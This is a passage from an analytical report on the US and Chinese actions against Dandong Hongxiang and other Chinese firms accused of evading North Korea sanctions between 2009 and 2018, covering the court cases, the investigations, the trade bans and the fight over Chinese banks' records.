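In June 2009, before OFAC listed Kwangson, ships carried 17,700 tonnes of urea to North Korea under a contract with Dandong Hongxiang. The buyer owed $7.2 million. After the listing, Kwangson's Dandong office paid the company in October and November, and two front companies, Blue Sea in Wales and Carbuncle in England, then sent $3.5 million to a Singapore supplier in seven instalments. Prosecutors could trace at least five of them through the United States. Because the cargo sailed before the listing, only the payments could have been an offence. The indictment dates the conspiracy from 9 December 2009, the day of Blue Sea's first instalment.

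The sugar contract followed the same pattern. On 1 December 2009 a commercial counsellor at the North Korean embassy in Beijing sent Zhou an email marked "Urgent", with two documents to pass to "CEO Ma". Under their terms, Kwangson's Dandong office would pay Dandong Hongxiang $6.85 million for refined sugar that a North Korean company was buying from a Canadian one. Dandong Hongxiang, described as "the agent of the North Korean party", would pay the Canadian seller $5,887,500 and keep a 10 per cent commission. Prosecutors assumed that the rest of the difference was for shipping and other costs. They described the contract in detail but traced no payment under it through an American bank.

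Ma's company charged high prices for these services. For an order of 6,000 tonnes of urea in early 2012, it paid two distributors $425 a tonne and charged the North Korean buyer $550, a difference of $750,000 in total. Prosecutors called this an inflated profit that reflected the legal risk. The indictment alleges more broadly that the defendants charged "substantially higher" prices for goods Kwangson bought or guaranteed than in deals without a sanctioned party.

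That claim is plausible, because a buyer with few other ways to pay has little bargaining power, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Neither court document gives the price of a comparable sale to an ordinary customer. The $125 difference may also have covered freight, since Dandong Hongxiang bought the urea in China and sent it to the North Korean port of Nampo. Half of the urea went on the *Pole Star 1*, which C4ADS lists in the group's fleet, so some of the markup may have stayed within Ma's group as a shipping charge.

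A Singapore distributor of tobacco, liquor and other goods received more dollars from Dandong Hongxiang than any other business in the forfeiture complaint. Dandong Hongxiang and 14 companies it controlled sent the distributor about $132 million through American banks after August 2010, when President Obama issued an order against the luxury trade with North Korea. The complaint does not connect these payments with Kwangson.

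Prosecutors thought the money paid for banned luxuries, and that the company had forged paperwork to disguise it. A 2013 invoice listed the distributor, a liquor merchant, as selling Dandong Hongxiang 40,000 tonnes of North Korean coal. It was nearly identical to a 2008 invoice that apparently involved a North Korean seller. Prosecutors used these payments as background and did not base the forfeiture claim on them.

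The charges cover conduct only up to September 2015, six months before the UN listed Kwangson. Prosecutors noted that in the summer of 2016 nearly $8 million connected to three of the front companies passed through US correspondent accounts. They did not say that any of this money was for Kwangson. If it was, it would be the only money in the case that moved for the bank while the bank was under UN sanctions.

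### The allegation about nuclear materials

The American charges concern dollar services to a bank, and the purchases they describe are sugar and fertiliser. The case is not about nuclear procurement, although the sanctions that the defendants allegedly evaded are aimed at proliferators and the title of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2016 announcement mentions North Korea's nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

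The connection to weapons is indirect. OFAC listed Kwangson for providing dollar services to Tanchon Commercial Bank and Korea Hyoksin Trading Corporation, two other North Korean organisations. It had acted against both because of their ties to the Korea Mining Development Trading Company, which it describes as the country's premier arms dealer. The Columbian reported that the US Treasury sanctioned Dandong Hongxiang on the day prosecutors unsealed the charges, and that it too cited financial services to Kwangson.

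The allegation about nuclear materials comes from the C4ADS and Asan study. The researchers started with 39 cargo ships that the UN Panel of Experts or the specialist news service NK News had linked to North Korea. They looked up each ship's owner and managers in a maritime database, then used company registries to find the directors and shareholders of those firms. They added the other companies those people ran, and those companies' ships. This produced a network of 562 names: 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies. One of the original ships, the *Pole Star*, apparently belonged to a Hong Kong company that Ma alone owned, which led them to the Liaoning Hongxiang Group.

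The method is good at finding connections that a government investigator can follow up, but it cannot show what the connected people and companies exchanged. A person or company could be included for sharing a director, a shareholder or a business address with someone already in the network. The researchers warned that they often had no financial records to confirm their suspicions, that much trade with North Korea was legal, and that they did not mean to accuse everyone they named. Hong Kong companies are also overrepresented, making up 160 of the 248 in the network, because the registry there was the easiest to search.

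The claims about nuclear materials rest on online listings and customs records. Advertisements and databases showed Dandong Hongxiang offering four products with possible military or nuclear uses: high-purity aluminium ingots, aluminium oxide and two tungsten compounds. An advertisement proves only that something was for sale, and one of these dated from 2008. The customs records are stronger evidence because they show two shipments of aluminium oxide to North Korea, worth $253,219 in total, as recently as September 2015.

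Aluminium oxide can protect parts of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from corrosion, but it is also common in abrasives and ceramics. The two shipments made up about 0.15 per cent of the company's recorded exports to North Korea, and the researchers could not identify the end user. They gave the value of the shipments but not the grade, so it is unclear whether the goods were on the dual-use list China had published two years earlier. The shipments would justify questions to the company and its customer, but they do not show that Dandong Hongxiang supplied a nuclear programme. Neither of the American court documents mentions them.

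The study is more persuasive on Zhou's front companies. C4ADS used Hong Kong's public registry to identify him as the sole owner of two, Fanwell and Win Trade Worldwide, and prosecutors named both a month later. According to *Forbes*, the two were among five Hong Kong companies that received a total of $300 million, supposedly for diesel, from businesses of Tay Za, a Burmese tycoon under US sanctions. The study's summary says the Liaoning Hongxiang Group's subsidiaries and affiliates received the whole sum, but the study documents Zhou's ownership of only two recipients and does not give their share.

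### The Chilbosan Hotel

The study also linked the group to North Korean hacking through the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning. Chinese business records show that Dandong Hongxiang owned 30 per cent of the hotel and a North Korean organisation, the Pyongyang Economic Exchange Society, owned the other 70 per cent. The claim that the hotel was a base for Bureau 121, a North Korean military hacking unit, comes from Kim Heung-kwang, a defector who had taught computer science in Pyongyang. Kim escaped in 2004 and said the unit's large-scale operations in China began in 2005, so he cannot have seen them from inside North Korea.

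Company and internet records link the hotel to Silibank, a service that relayed email between North Korea and the outside world. Silibank had the same address as the hotel, and its internet domain belonged to another joint venture of the two shareholders. Several North Korean organisations under sanctions had Silibank addresses, which is unsurprising in a country with very few connections abroad. C4ADS said the group's affiliates had helped to maintain North Korea's "cyber infrastructure", which is a fair description of an email relay but does not imply hacking. The study offers no evidence that Ma or her executives knew of hackers at the hotel, and the US charges against them do not mention it.

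## The Chinese investigation of September 2016 and what came of it

On 2 September 2016, before announcing an investigation, Chinese authorities froze Ma Xiaohong's investment in the company, according to government records cited in Reuters' *U.S., China to step up cooperation on North Korea* (2016). This was their first documented step against her. A magistrate judge in New Jersey had already signed the American criminal complaint on 3 August, but the U.S. Department of Justice did not unseal it until 26 September.

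### The order of events

| Date in 2016 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Security Council adopts Resolution 2270 and the UN lists Kwangson Bank | UN record |
| 3 August | A US judge signs the sealed complaint | US announcement |
| August | US prosecutors visit Beijing twice | Unnamed US officials |
| 2 September | Chinese authorities freeze Ma's investment | Chinese records, cited in the press |
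| 9 September | North Korea conducts its fifth nuclear test | Not in dispute |
| 12–18 September | Liaoning police announce their investigation | Police notice |
| 17–18 September | Ma leaves the provincial legislature | Press reports |
| 19 September | President Obama and Premier Li Keqiang agree to cooperate more on North Korea, including in law enforcement | White House statement |
| About 20 September | China's Foreign Ministry comments on the investigation; the C4ADS and Asan study comes out | Press reports |
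| 26 September | The US unseals the charges, sanctions the company and sues over 25 Chinese bank accounts | US announcements |
| 27 September | The Foreign Ministry objects to US jurisdiction | Press briefing |

The evidence for the visits to Beijing comes from unnamed American officials. Reuters cites a Wall Street Journal report that Justice Department prosecutors went there twice in August to tell Chinese counterparts about alleged crimes by Ma's group. A New York Times story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*, also reports two visits. Its source, a US law enforcement official, said the Americans had passed on allegations that the company was helping North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. The charges prosecutors later made public concern payments for a bank, so either they told Beijing more than they put in the complaint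 or the official overstated what they had told it. The two newspapers may have relied on the same people, and neither account includes Chinese confirmation.

The study's publication cannot have caused the police notice, although some press reports implied that the study had prompted the police to act. The study is dated August, but according to the Star-Advertiser the two institutes issued it on a Tuesday, evidently 20 September, a few days after the notice. Chinese officials may have known about the research earlier.

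### What the police announced

The Liaoning police said in an online notice that they had found that Dandong Hongxiang and "a relevant responsible individual" had long engaged in "suspected grave economic crimes during trading activities". They did not say whether that individual was Ma, or whether they were investigating the company because of its North Korean business. According to Reuters, they also said the suspects were cooperating. *Beijing rebuffs US charges for Chinese firm* (Zhang, 2016), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes them as having "due evidence in place".

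The published wording does not mention sanctions, weapons or Kwangson Bank. It credits the discovery to the Liaoning police and leaves out the Americans, although a US official claimed that the visits to Beijing had compelled the Chinese to act.

The police may have been vague on purpose, but they had little reason under Chinese criminal law to mention sanctions, and "economic crimes" could cover any offence they might have pursued, from smuggling to running an unlicensed payment business. The Star-Advertiser suggested, without giving a source, that the company's aluminium products were one target. It also reported that China's 2013 list of goods banned from export to North Korea included aluminium oxide. If the two shipments of September 2015 were of a listed grade, the police could have treated them as smuggling.

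The Foreign Ministry connected the case with North Korea, telling Reuters that the relevant departments were investigating the Liaoning Hongxiang Group and were following Resolution 2270. Fang Hong, a spokeswoman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, spoke more generally of "illegal behavior" and "economic crimes" (Toh, 2016, *The U.S. Sanctions a Chinese Firm Tied to North Korea's Nuclear Program*).

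The reference to Resolution 2270 is hard to reconcile with the American case, because the Security Council adopted the resolution in March 2016 and US prosecutors charged conduct that ended in September 2015. If Chinese police were enforcing the resolution, they must have been investigating more recent dealings. But if the crimes took place over "a long time", most of the Chinese case probably had nothing to do with the resolution. The two governments may have been investigating different acts by the same company.

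### Reports of arrests and frozen assets

The asset freeze is the best documented of the Chinese measures. The records date the freeze on Ma's investment to 2 September. Reuters also cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on government and corporate filings, that Chinese authorities had frozen certain assets of the company, Ma, and some of her relatives and associates in the preceding weeks. A freeze keeps an owner from selling or moving property during an investigation. It is not a punishment, and the authorities can lift it without announcing a result.

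The evidence that police detained Ma is weaker. South Korea's JoongAng Daily, citing unnamed sources, reported that police had detained her in August and were investigating three of her siblings. *Beijing investigating North Korean bank, report says* (2016), an Associated Press story in the Macau Daily Times, repeated this and attributed it to the JoongAng Daily. *Chinese Company Charged with Facilitating North Korea Money Laundering* (Ching, 2016), a Voice of America article, stated the August detention as fact without citing a source. It appeared on the same day as the JoongAng report and gives no additional detail, so it may only repeat that report.

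Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site that relies on anonymous contacts in North Korea and China, gave a different date for Ma's arrest in a report that Katzeff Silberstein reproduced on the blog North Korean Economy Watch. One source told the site that law enforcement officers from Shenyang, the provincial capital, had arrested her in September. The source also claimed that her company had hidden banned metal and tank battery components in shipments of apples, and had sold North Korean military contacts dozens of tools for making weapons at 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) each. A second source said the authorities had impounded seven of the company's ships at Donggang, a port near Dandong. Daily NK also reported that some 30 people were under investigation and that Dandong's customs office expected a major reshuffle.

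Most of these claims have no other support. The claim about the tools is also hard to believe, since two dozen of them would have cost $36 million, more than a fifth of the value of all the exports to North Korea that C4ADS traced to the company over almost five years. The claim about the ships is easier to test, because commercial ships broadcast their positions, so tracking data would show seven vessels stuck in one harbour.

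It is still fairly likely that Ma was in custody or under close police control by late September. The police said suspects were cooperating, and people who answered the phone at her offices told the Star-Advertiser that they could not speak to journalists or did not know where she was. But the Liaoning police declined to comment, and no Chinese authority is known to have confirmed her arrest.

JoongAng Daily is also the source for the inquiry into Kwangson Bank. It reported that Chinese authorities had ordered the bank's Dandong branch to close under the March sanctions, but that the branch had secretly kept operating on the 13th floor of a building occupied by the Hongxiang group. In the version Toh cites, the inquiry concerned a top bank official at that branch. China's Foreign Ministry and its banking regulator did not respond when the Associated Press asked about it.

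The story is plausible. The American court documents describe payments from a Kwangson office in Dandong to Ma's company, and a branch that stayed open after March 2016 would explain why the Foreign Ministry cited Resolution 2270. It would also have embarrassed Beijing, because a bank on the UN list would have operated in a Chinese city for up to six months. But the story depends on one newspaper's anonymous sources, and it is unclear what happened to the office or its staff.

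### The American action of 26 September

That Monday, the US government unsealed the criminal complaint, and OFAC put Dandong Hongxiang, Ma and the three executives on its sanctions list. The Justice Department also filed a civil suit for all the money in 25 Chinese bank accounts and asked the court to freeze the money while the suit continued.

The measures differ in how much they depend on China. The criminal charges can go to trial only if the defendants come within reach of an American court, and China's extradition law bars it from handing over its own citizens. The listing took effect immediately but did not reach property in China. The civil suit most directly threatened money held in China. It was a claim against the funds themselves, so the court did not need the defendants to appear, and the government could collect from the banks' US correspondent accounts.

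Press reports confused the last two measures. Ching wrote that the Treasury had frozen the 25 accounts and 21 front companies. But Paner, a sanctions lawyer, points out in the note *U.S. Department of Justice and OFAC Take Action Against Chinese Network* that OFAC did not put the front companies on its list. Their names appeared only in the Justice Department's civil complaint. An automatic check against OFAC's list would therefore have missed them, though a compliance officer who read the complaint could have added them to a bank's filter.

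The suit put money held at 12 Chinese banks at risk but did not accuse the banks of wrongdoing. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove any, because their own case was that the defendants had deceived banks.

American officials presented the action as both cooperation and a warning. In the Reuters story *The U.S. Is Probing More Chinese Firms over North Korea Sanction Breaches*, Toh (2016) described it as the first such step against a Chinese firm. Two days later Daniel Fried, the State Department's coordinator for sanctions policy, told a Senate hearing that Washington was "actively looking at a number of targets" and was willing to sanction other Chinese companies. He called dealing with North Korean companies "risky; frankly not worth it" for Chinese banks and firms. He also said the preferred option was for China to do more itself.

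The extent of the cooperation is unclear. In its announcement, the Justice Department thanked FBI offices in Phoenix and Newark and its own office for international affairs, but no Chinese agency, and did not mention that Chinese police were investigating the same company. Governments sometimes keep such help quiet at the other side's request, so China may still have helped. The reported exchange was one-way, however, with Americans bringing evidence to Beijing.

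### The Foreign Ministry's reply

China objected to the charges but did not defend the company. On 27 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said that China opposed any country's "long-arm jurisdiction" over Chinese companies or individuals, and had told the United States so. He also said that China would punish anyone who broke the rules and, if necessary, cooperate with other countries on the basis of mutual respect and equality, according to Reuters' *China upset as U.S. sanctions firm tied to North Korea nuclear program* (2016). Two days later, after Fried's testimony, he added a condition, saying that China would punish violators severely "if there is verified evidence of violations", according to Toh.

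Zhang's article in China Daily quoted Zhang Liangui, the Central Party School scholar who had commented on the bank closure of 2013. He said that China had jurisdiction over the case, so its government had no duty to respond to any improper American request. On this view, Beijing could refuse American demands on the grounds that its own police were already investigating. It could also take evidence from American prosecutors and still reject their right to try the case.

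### Explanations for the timing

The timing of the first Chinese measures suggests that American evidence prompted them. In June, China's Ministry of Commerce gave the Hongxiang group a licence to import oil products, which private companies can do only with special permission, according to the Star-Advertiser. At least one central ministry still considered the group a suitable business, then. The reported visits by American prosecutors followed, and within three months of the licence the authorities had frozen Ma's investment. The official who said that the visits had compelled China to act had an obvious interest in taking credit. But Cheng Xiaohe, a North Korea expert at Renmin University in Beijing, gave reporters a similar explanation, saying, "If the United States makes concrete allegations, China has to oblige."

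If the prosecutors travelled after 3 August, they also had leverage, because a judge had already signed their complaint and they could publish it whether or not China acted. Beijing therefore had to expect the case to become public, and the Chinese police would look better if they announced an investigation first.

American pressure on Chinese companies in general had been growing since the beginning of the year. Congress had passed a law aimed at forcing Beijing to penalise companies that did business with North Korea. In June the Treasury named North Korea a "primary money laundering concern", under the same legal power it had used against Banco Delta Asia in 2005. Paner notes that the Treasury described North Korea as using front companies based in China to reach the international financial system. The emails and bank records that American investigators had collected on Dandong Hongxiang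 better explain why police chose that company, since the American measures affected every Chinese company in the trade.

The freeze came a week before North Korea's September nuclear test, so anger at that test cannot have started the investigation. The previous test, in January, had brought no known measure against the company by June. The September test may still have affected the decision to make the investigation public. People's Daily (2016) reported in *外交部副部长:朝鲜核试验不利于半岛和平与稳定* that China's vice foreign minister, Zhang Yesui, met the North Korean ambassador the day after the test and told him that nuclear testing ran counter to the world's expectations and increased tension on the peninsula. The police notice followed within about a week. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fox News, took it as a sign of Beijing's growing frustration with its neighbour.

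Friendlier relations with Washington are unlikely to explain the investigation. China was protesting that summer against an American decision to station a missile defence system in South Korea. Xi Jinping raised the matter with Obama when they met in Hangzhou in September, but they did not settle it.

China may also have wanted to keep control of the case and protect its banks. Cheng did not expect a sweeping inquiry into trade with North Korea, and suggested that the government might focus on one relatively small company while warning larger businesses, such as banks, about the consequences of dealing with the North. The available trade figures are consistent with a narrow case. DW's *China opposes US sanctions against firm tied to North Korea* (2016) reported that Chinese imports of North Korean coal had risen by almost 60 per cent since April, when China's restrictions took effect. According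 to Stephan Haggard, a Korea specialist at the University of California, San Diego, cited in the Star-Advertiser, coal sales had fallen by 12 per cent since the sanctions took effect. The two figures probably compare different months, but neither suggests that China had stopped the trade.

There is less evidence that China traded its investigation for American restraint towards the banks. Prosecutors left the banks out of the charges, but they had legal reasons for this, and no official on either side has described such a deal. The civil suit also makes a deal less likely, because a government that had promised to spare the banks would have been unlikely to sue over money in 25 of their accounts, although Beijing may have asked for more than it got.

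Liaoning's vote-buying scandal would be a purely domestic explanation. In September 2016 the authorities removed a large part of the province's legislature after finding that delegates had bribed their way into it. CCAS's *CHINA-LEADERSHIP*, a digest by an Indian research centre, cites a 13 September report by Xinhua, China's official news agency, that 523 of the 613 provincial delegates had lost their seats, and a provincial newspaper's report of 19 September that more than 450 had resigned. The Star-Advertiser also gives a figure of 452, so the larger number may include everyone implicated in the scandal.

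Ma was one of the 452. The Star-Advertiser said the authorities had stripped her of her membership, while Reuters said she had resigned at the weekend, which would be 17 or 18 September. Chinese officials often let people resign before formally removing them, so the two accounts may describe the same event.

Losing her seat made Ma easier to arrest, because Chinese police need the consent of a provincial congress or its standing committee to arrest one of its delegates. She also lost political standing. She had enjoyed the support of the Dandong government in particular, and a seat in the legislature gave businesspeople access to powerful officials. In 2006 she had told the newspaper Southern Weekly that if the political winds changed, her business would be "smashed to smithereens".

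The scandal does not explain why the police investigated her company's trade. Hundreds of delegates lost their seats over it, and dozens of them ran companies, but the notice concerned a North Korea trader whom American prosecutors had reportedly just complained about. The freeze on her investment also came about two weeks before she left the legislature. The scandal may have made it easier for the province to act against her, or for Beijing to make it do so.

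American evidence therefore best explains why the authorities turned to this company in late summer. It is harder to explain why they told the public. The police notice came after the nuclear test, in the week the scandal broke and shortly before the American charges, and any of these could have been the reason.

### What became of Ma and her company

The known public record of the Chinese case ends in the autumn of 2016. There is no known published Chinese verdict against Ma, her executives or the company, and no known announcement that the police dropped the case.

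The silence since the investigation is compatible with several outcomes, including punishment. Chinese courts publish many of their judgments but withhold those that involve state secrets, and a case about payments for a North Korean bank could easily be one of them. The authorities could also have fined the company without a trial, or convicted Ma of bribery in connection with her seat, in a judgment that might not mention North Korea. Or they may have questioned her, frozen her assets for a time and let her go.

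The next reported step in the American criminal case came on 22 July 2019, when a grand jury in Newark indicted the company, Ma, Zhou, Hong and Luo on the same three charges as in the complaint. In the federal system, a complaint is enough for an arrest, but a trial for a serious crime normally requires an indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice gave the maximum sentences as 20 years for violating the sanctions, five for conspiring to violate them and 20 for conspiring to launder money. The fines could reach $1.75 million for each person.

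Magnier reports in *US charges 4 executives of Chinese company with evading North Korea sanctions* that a department spokesman told Agence France-Presse that the four were not in US custody and that the department believed they were in China. The spokesman did not say whether they were free or in prison there.

The Justice Department did not mention the Chinese investigation in its announcement. John Demers, head of the department's national security division, called the indictment "the first step in bringing them to justice". He might have phrased it differently if he had known of convictions in Chinese courts, although a foreign conviction would not have prevented an American prosecution. His words are at most a hint that Washington did not consider the matter settled in China.

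The announcement also does not mention the civil suit, so it does not show whether the United States ever collected any of the money in the 25 accounts. Such a suit can end without a trial if nobody claims the funds. To contest it, Ma's company would have had to answer the allegations in an American court.

The fate of the four accused was still unknown in December 2026. It was also unclear whether Dandong Hongxiang still existed, or whether the Chinese authorities had kept the assets they froze, returned them or passed them to someone else.

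## Closures, bank orders and US charges in 2017 and 2018

China made no other announcement like the one about Dandong Hongxiang over the next two years. It restricted trade with North Korea more tightly than ever before, but it did so through notices that covered whole categories of goods and companies, while the United States took action against specific Chinese companies.

### The trade bans

On 18 February 2017 China suspended imports of North Korean coal for the rest of the year. Coal was the North's main source of foreign currency, bringing in more than $1 billion a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaints to Forfeit More Than $11 Million*. UN Resolution 2321 had capped the North's coal exports for 2017 at about $400 million or 7.5 million tonnes. At the usual rate, the first seven weeks of trade that year would have used well under half of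 the dollar limit, so the suspension probably went further than the resolution required at the time.

The later bans followed new UN resolutions.

| Date | Chinese measure | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Suspension of coal imports for the rest of the year | 2321 |
| August 2017 | Ban on imports of coal, iron ore, lead and seafood; ban on new joint ventures | 2371 |
| September 2017 | Limit on exports of refined petroleum; ban on textile imports; closure of North Korean companies | 2375 |
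| January 2018 | Ban on exports of industrial machinery, metals and vehicles | 2397 |

Niu's list of Chinese notices for these years also includes limits on work permits for North Koreans and orders barring certain ships from port. Among these measures, the port orders come closest to naming offenders, and the UN committee supplied the ships' names.

The total ban on North Korean coal was easier to enforce than the rules it replaced, because customs officers needed to know only where a cargo came from, not what it was for. Banning a whole category of goods also requires no evidence, foreign or domestic, against any particular company, and Beijing does not have to admit that a Chinese company did anything wrong. Such a ban hurts every trader in those goods, including those who had followed the rules.

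According to Chinese customs, recorded imports from North Korea fell by a third in 2017, to $1.72 billion, and by a further 88 per cent in 2018. Recorded exports to North Korea rose by 8 per cent in 2017, to $3.34 billion, and then fell by a third in 2018.

Resolution 2397 gave UN members 90 days to report on what they had done, so China's account of its new export bans was due in March 2018. According to Niu, China has filed such reports on time, and they cite more than 20 domestic laws and regulations. The UN committee cannot learn from a list of laws how often officials apply them.

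### The closure order and the Chilbosan Hotel

On 28 September 2017 China's Ministry of Commerce and company regulator ordered North Korean businesses in China, including joint ventures with Chinese partners, to close. They had until 9 January 2018, 120 days after the adoption of Resolution 2375 on 11 September, according to BusinessLIVE's *After UN sanctions China orders North Korean companies to close by January* (2017). Joint ventures that Chinese companies had set up abroad with North Korean partners also had to close, but Chen (2017) notes in *DPRK joint ventures ordered to shut down* that the order gave no deadline for them. Non-profit bodies could stay open with government approval, according to JURIST's *China implements UN sanctions on North Korea* (2017).

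The 2017 order had a clear legal basis. Arms Control Wonk (2018), a non-proliferation blog, analysed a notice applying the order and found that the notice cited Resolution 2375 and the ministry's order number. The Liaoning police had cited no resolution or ministry order in 2016, when they announced "economic crimes" at Dandong Hongxiang. To close a joint venture under the 2017 order, a company registrar has to establish only that one of the partners is North Korean.

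The best-known business to close was the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, a joint venture between Dandong Hongxiang and a North Korean organisation. It shut in January 2018, as the deadline arrived. A defector had called the hotel a base for hackers, but the order applied to it as a joint venture, so the closure does not imply that Chinese officials believed the claim or had investigated it.

### Instructions to the banks

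The banking measures are less well documented. In September 2017 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that China's central bank had told banks to refuse new North Korean customers and wind down loans to existing ones. President Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for the reported instruction. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the account did not match the facts, and China has published no such instruction.

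The report is still credible because Chinese banks had reportedly received a similar private instruction in 2013, and the central bank had a strong reason to act in 2017. In June the US Treasury had moved to cut off a Chinese bank from the US financial system, and on 21 September Trump signed an executive order that put other foreign banks at the same risk. If the instruction was as Reuters described it, it too applied to a category, this time of customers, and the central bank did not accuse any bank of having served customers it should have refused.

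### American cases against named companies

On 29 June 2017 the US Treasury's FinCEN bureau found the Bank of Dandong, in which Dandong Hongxiang owned shares, to be a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to bar American banks from holding correspondent accounts for it. The Treasury's *FinCEN Further Restricts North Korea’s Access to the U.S. Financial System* alleges that the bank handled millions of dollars for companies involved in North Korea's weapons programmes, and that some of its customers were on both UN and American lists.

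The Treasury had used the same legal power against Banco Delta Asia. It took 18 months to finalize its proposal in that case, but only about four in this one. The later measure was still in force in July 2023, when FinCEN (2023) proposed to renew its paperwork requirement without change.

Two weeks before the finding against the bank, prosecutors in Washington had sued to forfeit $1,902,976 from Mingzheng International Trading, a Shenyang company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit More Than $1.9 Million* (2017) describes the company as a front for a covert Chinese branch of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, whose account Bank of China had closed in 2013. A Chinese citizen with long-standing ties to the Foreign Trade Bank allegedly ran the branch. The money had passed through the United States in October and November 2015.

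In August 2017 US prosecutors sued to obtain $4,083,935 from Dandong Zhicheng Metallic Material, which they called one of China's largest importers of North Korean coal. They alleged that its owner, Chi Yupeng, controlled a group of front companies that was among North Korea's largest financial facilitators. In the scheme they described, which resembled barter, Dandong Zhicheng bought coal but didn't send all the money to North Korea. Instead it paid foreign suppliers in dollars for sugar, rubber, petroleum products and soybean oil that went there. Prosecutors treated purchases such as soybean oil, for which a minerals company has no obvious use, as evidence.

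In November 2017 the US Treasury added three more Dandong trading companies to its sanctions list: Dandong Kehua, Dandong Xianghe and Dandong Hongda. According to The Daily Star, the Treasury said they had together done more than $750 million of trade with North Korea. The summary of the American case does not separate legal goods from banned ones, so the figure does not show how much of that trade was illegal.

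No Chinese investigation of any of these six targets, or of Chi personally, is publicly known. The Chinese authorities may have investigated quietly, but they announced nothing comparable to the notice of September 2016, and their public replies were about American conduct. The Macau Daily Times' *US accuses Chinese company of transferring N. Korean money* (2017) reports that, after the suit against Mingzheng, China objected to governments extending their laws to cover other countries. In August the Chinese embassy in Washington urged the United States to correct its mistake. The Foreign Ministry opposed the Bank of Dandong measure and the November listings as unilateral sanctions.

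Chinese law partly explains the lack of prosecutions. The UN added the Foreign Trade Bank to its sanctions list only in August 2017, nearly two years after Mingzheng's alleged payments, and buying coal for civilian purposes had been legal in China until the suspension. But Chinese police could have investigated two of the allegations without recognising American sanctions. A covert branch of a foreign bank would need a licence in any country, and the Treasury alleged that Bank of Dandong had customers on the UN list.

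The coal ban may have harmed Chi's business more than a prosecution would have. If Dandong Zhicheng was as large an importer as prosecutors claimed, the February 2017 notice closed its main legal trade, though it did not name the company. Prosecutors traced the money they sought to a transfer on 21 June 2017, four months into the suspension, from Dandong Zhicheng to a front company run by one of its employees. They linked the transfer to coal sales but did not say when the coal had entered China.

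### The fight over the banks' records

The Mingzheng investigation led to a dispute that shows more about Chinese cooperation than the public statements do. In December 2017 American prosecutors subpoenaed three Chinese banks for records of a company that had acted as a front for a North Korean entity. The courts blacked out all the names, but Zagaris (2019), in a newsletter on international enforcement law, identifies the company as Mingzheng. The banks appear to be China Merchants Bank, Bank of Communications and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contempt Against Chinese Banks in N.K. Sanctions Case Is Upheld* (2019). All three said they were not under investigation. Two of them had also held accounts for Dandong Hongxiang's front companies.

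The sums were much larger than those in the June 2017 lawsuit. Howell (2019), in *In re Grand Jury Investigation of Possible Violations*, counts $105.3 million in dollar transactions between October 2012 and January 2015, nearly all of them through two of the three banks.

American investigators already knew about the transfers because American correspondent banks had handled them. They wanted documents that only the Chinese banks had: account-opening papers, signature cards, invoices the company had shown and records of who paid money in. These could identify the people behind the company and the source of its funds.

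The United States and China have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2000. American prosecutors send a request to China's Ministry of Justice, which obtains the records and passes them on. In this case prosecutors bypassed that process. Two of the banks had branches in the United States, which a grand jury could subpoena. The third had only correspondent accounts there, so prosecutors used a section of the Patriot Act that lets them demand foreign records from any bank with such an account. A bank that refuses can lose the account. Cassella, a former federal prosecutor, writes in *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* (2019) that American officials regard such demands as a last resort and rarely approve them.

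In January 2018, China's central bank and its banking regulator told the third bank that it could lawfully comply only through the legal assistance agreement. American officials travelled to China twice that year but reached no settlement. In October, China passed a law barring anyone in the country from giving evidence to a foreign criminal investigation without official approval, and US prosecutors went to court the next month.

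In March 2019, Beryl Howell, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, ordered the banks to comply. They refused, and in April she held them in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day, but suspended the fines while they appealed. An appeals court upheld her orders on 30 July.

Both courts had to decide whether a request through the agreement would have worked. *In re: Sealed Case* (Tatel, 2019), the appeals court's opinion, cites an American official's sworn figures. The United States had made 50 requests to China for bank records in about ten years. It received no relevant records in 35 cases and considered most of the answers in the other 15 late or inadequate. At most one of the ten most recent requests had produced a response.

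An FBI agent also described a "nearly identical" case involving North Korea, in which China agreed in principle to cooperate on American requests for bank records but then gave a series of excuses and never handed any over. The court does not name the case. OFK's *Court orders three Chinese banks to comply with subpoenas* (2019), a post on a blog that campaigns for stricter sanctions, says that prosecutors had cited Dandong Hongxiang as an example of Chinese obstruction, so it is probably the same case. If so, the cooperation that both governments spoke of in September 2016 did not extend to bank records, even while Chinese police were investigating the company. The agent suggested that China withheld the records because they might reflect badly on its government and banks.

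China's position was stronger than the result suggests. Its Ministry of Justice wrote to Howell twice, promising to handle any American request promptly, but the Americans never made one. They admitted that China had sometimes supplied satisfactory records, and they could not cite a case in which the ministry had broken such a promise. The figure of 50 requests covers all kinds of crime, and the opinion doesn't compare China with other countries, some of which may be just as slow. American officials themselves decided which answers were inadequate. Tatel called the decision to enforce the subpoenas "a hard call".

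Even so, 35 failures in 50 is a poor record, and the dispute shows that the United States needs China's help to get some kinds of evidence. It can follow dollars on its own as long as they pass through American banks. Without China's help, it cannot easily learn who opened an account in Shenyang, and it cannot follow a payment in Chinese currency at all. The published opinions do not show whether the three banks ever produced the records.

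The Chinese authorities threatened the three banks with penalties if they complied with the American court. Howell found no example of a Chinese state-owned company that had suffered severely for obeying a foreign court, and thought the government was unlikely to ruin banks it partly owned. The banks still chose to risk American fines, and followed their regulators' direct instruction for as long as they could appeal. In 2007 Bank of China had feared the United States more than its own government, but the Chinese government had not ordered it to stay out of the matter.

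### Easing in 2018

Kim Jong Un first visited China as North Korea's leader from 25 to 28 March 2018, and observers commonly date an easing of Chinese enforcement from then. The UN Panel of Experts' annual report covering the period, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (Griffiths, Andrieu and colleagues, 2019), describes a "massive increase" in illegal transfers of fuel and coal between ships at sea and concludes that these transfers had made the latest sanctions ineffective.

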